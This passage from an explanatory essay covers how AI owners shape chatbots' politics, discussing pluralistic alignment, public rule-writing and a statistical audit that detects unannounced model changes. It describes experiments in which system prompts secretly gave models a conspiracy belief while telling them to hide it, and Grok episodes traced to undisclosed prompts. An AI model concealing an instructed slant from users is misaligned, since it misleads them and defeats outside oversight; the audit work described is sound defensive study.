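Owners could also give up some control over a model's politics through pluralistic alignment, which means training models to serve people whose values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three forms of it. A model can present the whole range of reasonable answers, let users steer it towards a particular outlook, or give different answers in proportion to how common they are in a population.

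Letting users steer a model's politics fits well with the idea that the owner shouldn't decide for everyone. But the owner still chooses the default, which many people will never change, and writes the description of each setting. A user who picks "conservative" therefore gets the company's idea of a conservative. Such settings can also strengthen chatbots' existing tendency to agree with users' politics.

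If 60% of people supported the death penalty, a model that matched public opinion would support it in about six answers out of ten. Its answers would represent the public as a whole, but each user might hear only one side.

Presenting the full range of perspectives comes closest to a two-sided answer, and researchers have begun to measure it. In a study of 1,208 people, Poole-Dayan and colleagues developed a score for the proportion of mainstream perspectives that an answer includes. Stray and colleagues object that the score always rises when a model adds another perspective, even though a longer answer is harder to read and the added view may lower another group's approval.

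The public can also help write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. Such a process gives people outside the company a say in the standard, which none of the company tests do. But the organisers decide whom to invite, which proposals to merge and how to turn them into training rules. A majority can also vote for a slanted rule, and Americans have no special claim to write rules for users in Sweden.

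Phan and colleagues suggest that developers could follow a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly selected people who study an issue and recommend a policy. They note that the midpoint on an issue isn't always what people would agree on after discussion. In one version, by Mazeika and colleagues, language models play the citizens. This is much cheaper than a real assembly, but it uses models to decide what the politics of models should be, so any political lean in the simulated citizens could end up in the result.

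### Detecting a change that nobody announced

The disclosure condition would be weak if only the owner knew when he had broken it. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical test that lets outsiders check a model for changes using only its answers, without access to its prompt or internal workings.

An auditor asks a model several times each of a few open questions on a sensitive subject, such as religion or politics, and repeats the process later. Repeated answers always vary a little, so different wording alone proves nothing. The auditor tests whether the two batches of answers differ more than chance would explain.

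1. A program turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers have similar vectors.
2. The auditor averages the vectors in each batch, giving *m*₁ for the earlier answers and *m*₂ for the later ones.
3. The program calculates how similar the averages are from the angle between them: similarity = (*m*₁ · *m*₂) / (|*m*₁| |*m*₂|).
4. For each question, it mixes the earlier and later answers together, divides them at random into two new batches and calculates the similarity again. It repeats this many times.
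5. The *p*-value is the share of random divisions that are at least as dissimilar as the real batches. If it is below 0.05, the auditor reports a change.

The random divisions show how far apart two batches would be if nothing had changed. If almost none of them produce a gap as large as the one between the real batches, the date of the answers probably makes a difference.

Kröger and Barkett tested the method by altering system prompts. Some alterations gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or Claude Sonnet 4 a religious outlook. Others made the model believe a political conspiracy theory but told it not to mention this, and the auditor asked about politics in general. On every model, the test caught at least 73 of 77 religious alterations and at least 61 of 62 political ones, with at most one false alarm per experiment. With Grok 4's published prompt, it correctly classified all 37 comparisons in which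 they had added a conservative Christian outlook and all 13 in which they had changed nothing.

The perfect result for Grok is less impressive than it sounds, because all 37 comparisons used the same altered prompt. A company trying to avoid notice might make a smaller change on a single topic. The experiments also covered only system prompts, so they don't show how well the test would detect gradual retraining.

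The method is also so sensitive that, in earlier work, even typing errors in a prompt could set off an alarm, and an alarm doesn't show whether the answers moved left, moved right or just became shorter. An auditor who checked 20 topics every week at the 0.05 threshold would expect about one false alarm a week even if the model never changed. A sensible auditor would therefore treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely, perhaps by running Anthropic's pairs or asking people from both parties to rate the old and new answers.

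The method also depends on someone having saved answers from before the change. Saved answers weren't needed in July 2025, because the New York Times could recreate earlier versions of Grok from its published prompts. Published prompts also let critics dispute the exact wording of an instruction and test what each line does.

But published prompts contain only what the company puts in them. Kröger and Barkett couldn't test the altered prompt behind Grok 3's unsolicited claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, because xAI never released it. The lines that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts were also missing from its published prompts. A prompt also doesn't show what a company taught the model in training or which sources the model's search tool prefers.

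Outsiders can therefore learn more by both comparing answers over time and reading published prompts than by doing either alone. If the answers change on the day a company publishes a new prompt, the prompt is the likely cause, and outsiders can check by testing the model with the old prompt. If the answers change but the published prompt doesn't, the company has probably changed the model, its search tool or some text that users can't see, and an auditor with saved answers can ask the company which it was.
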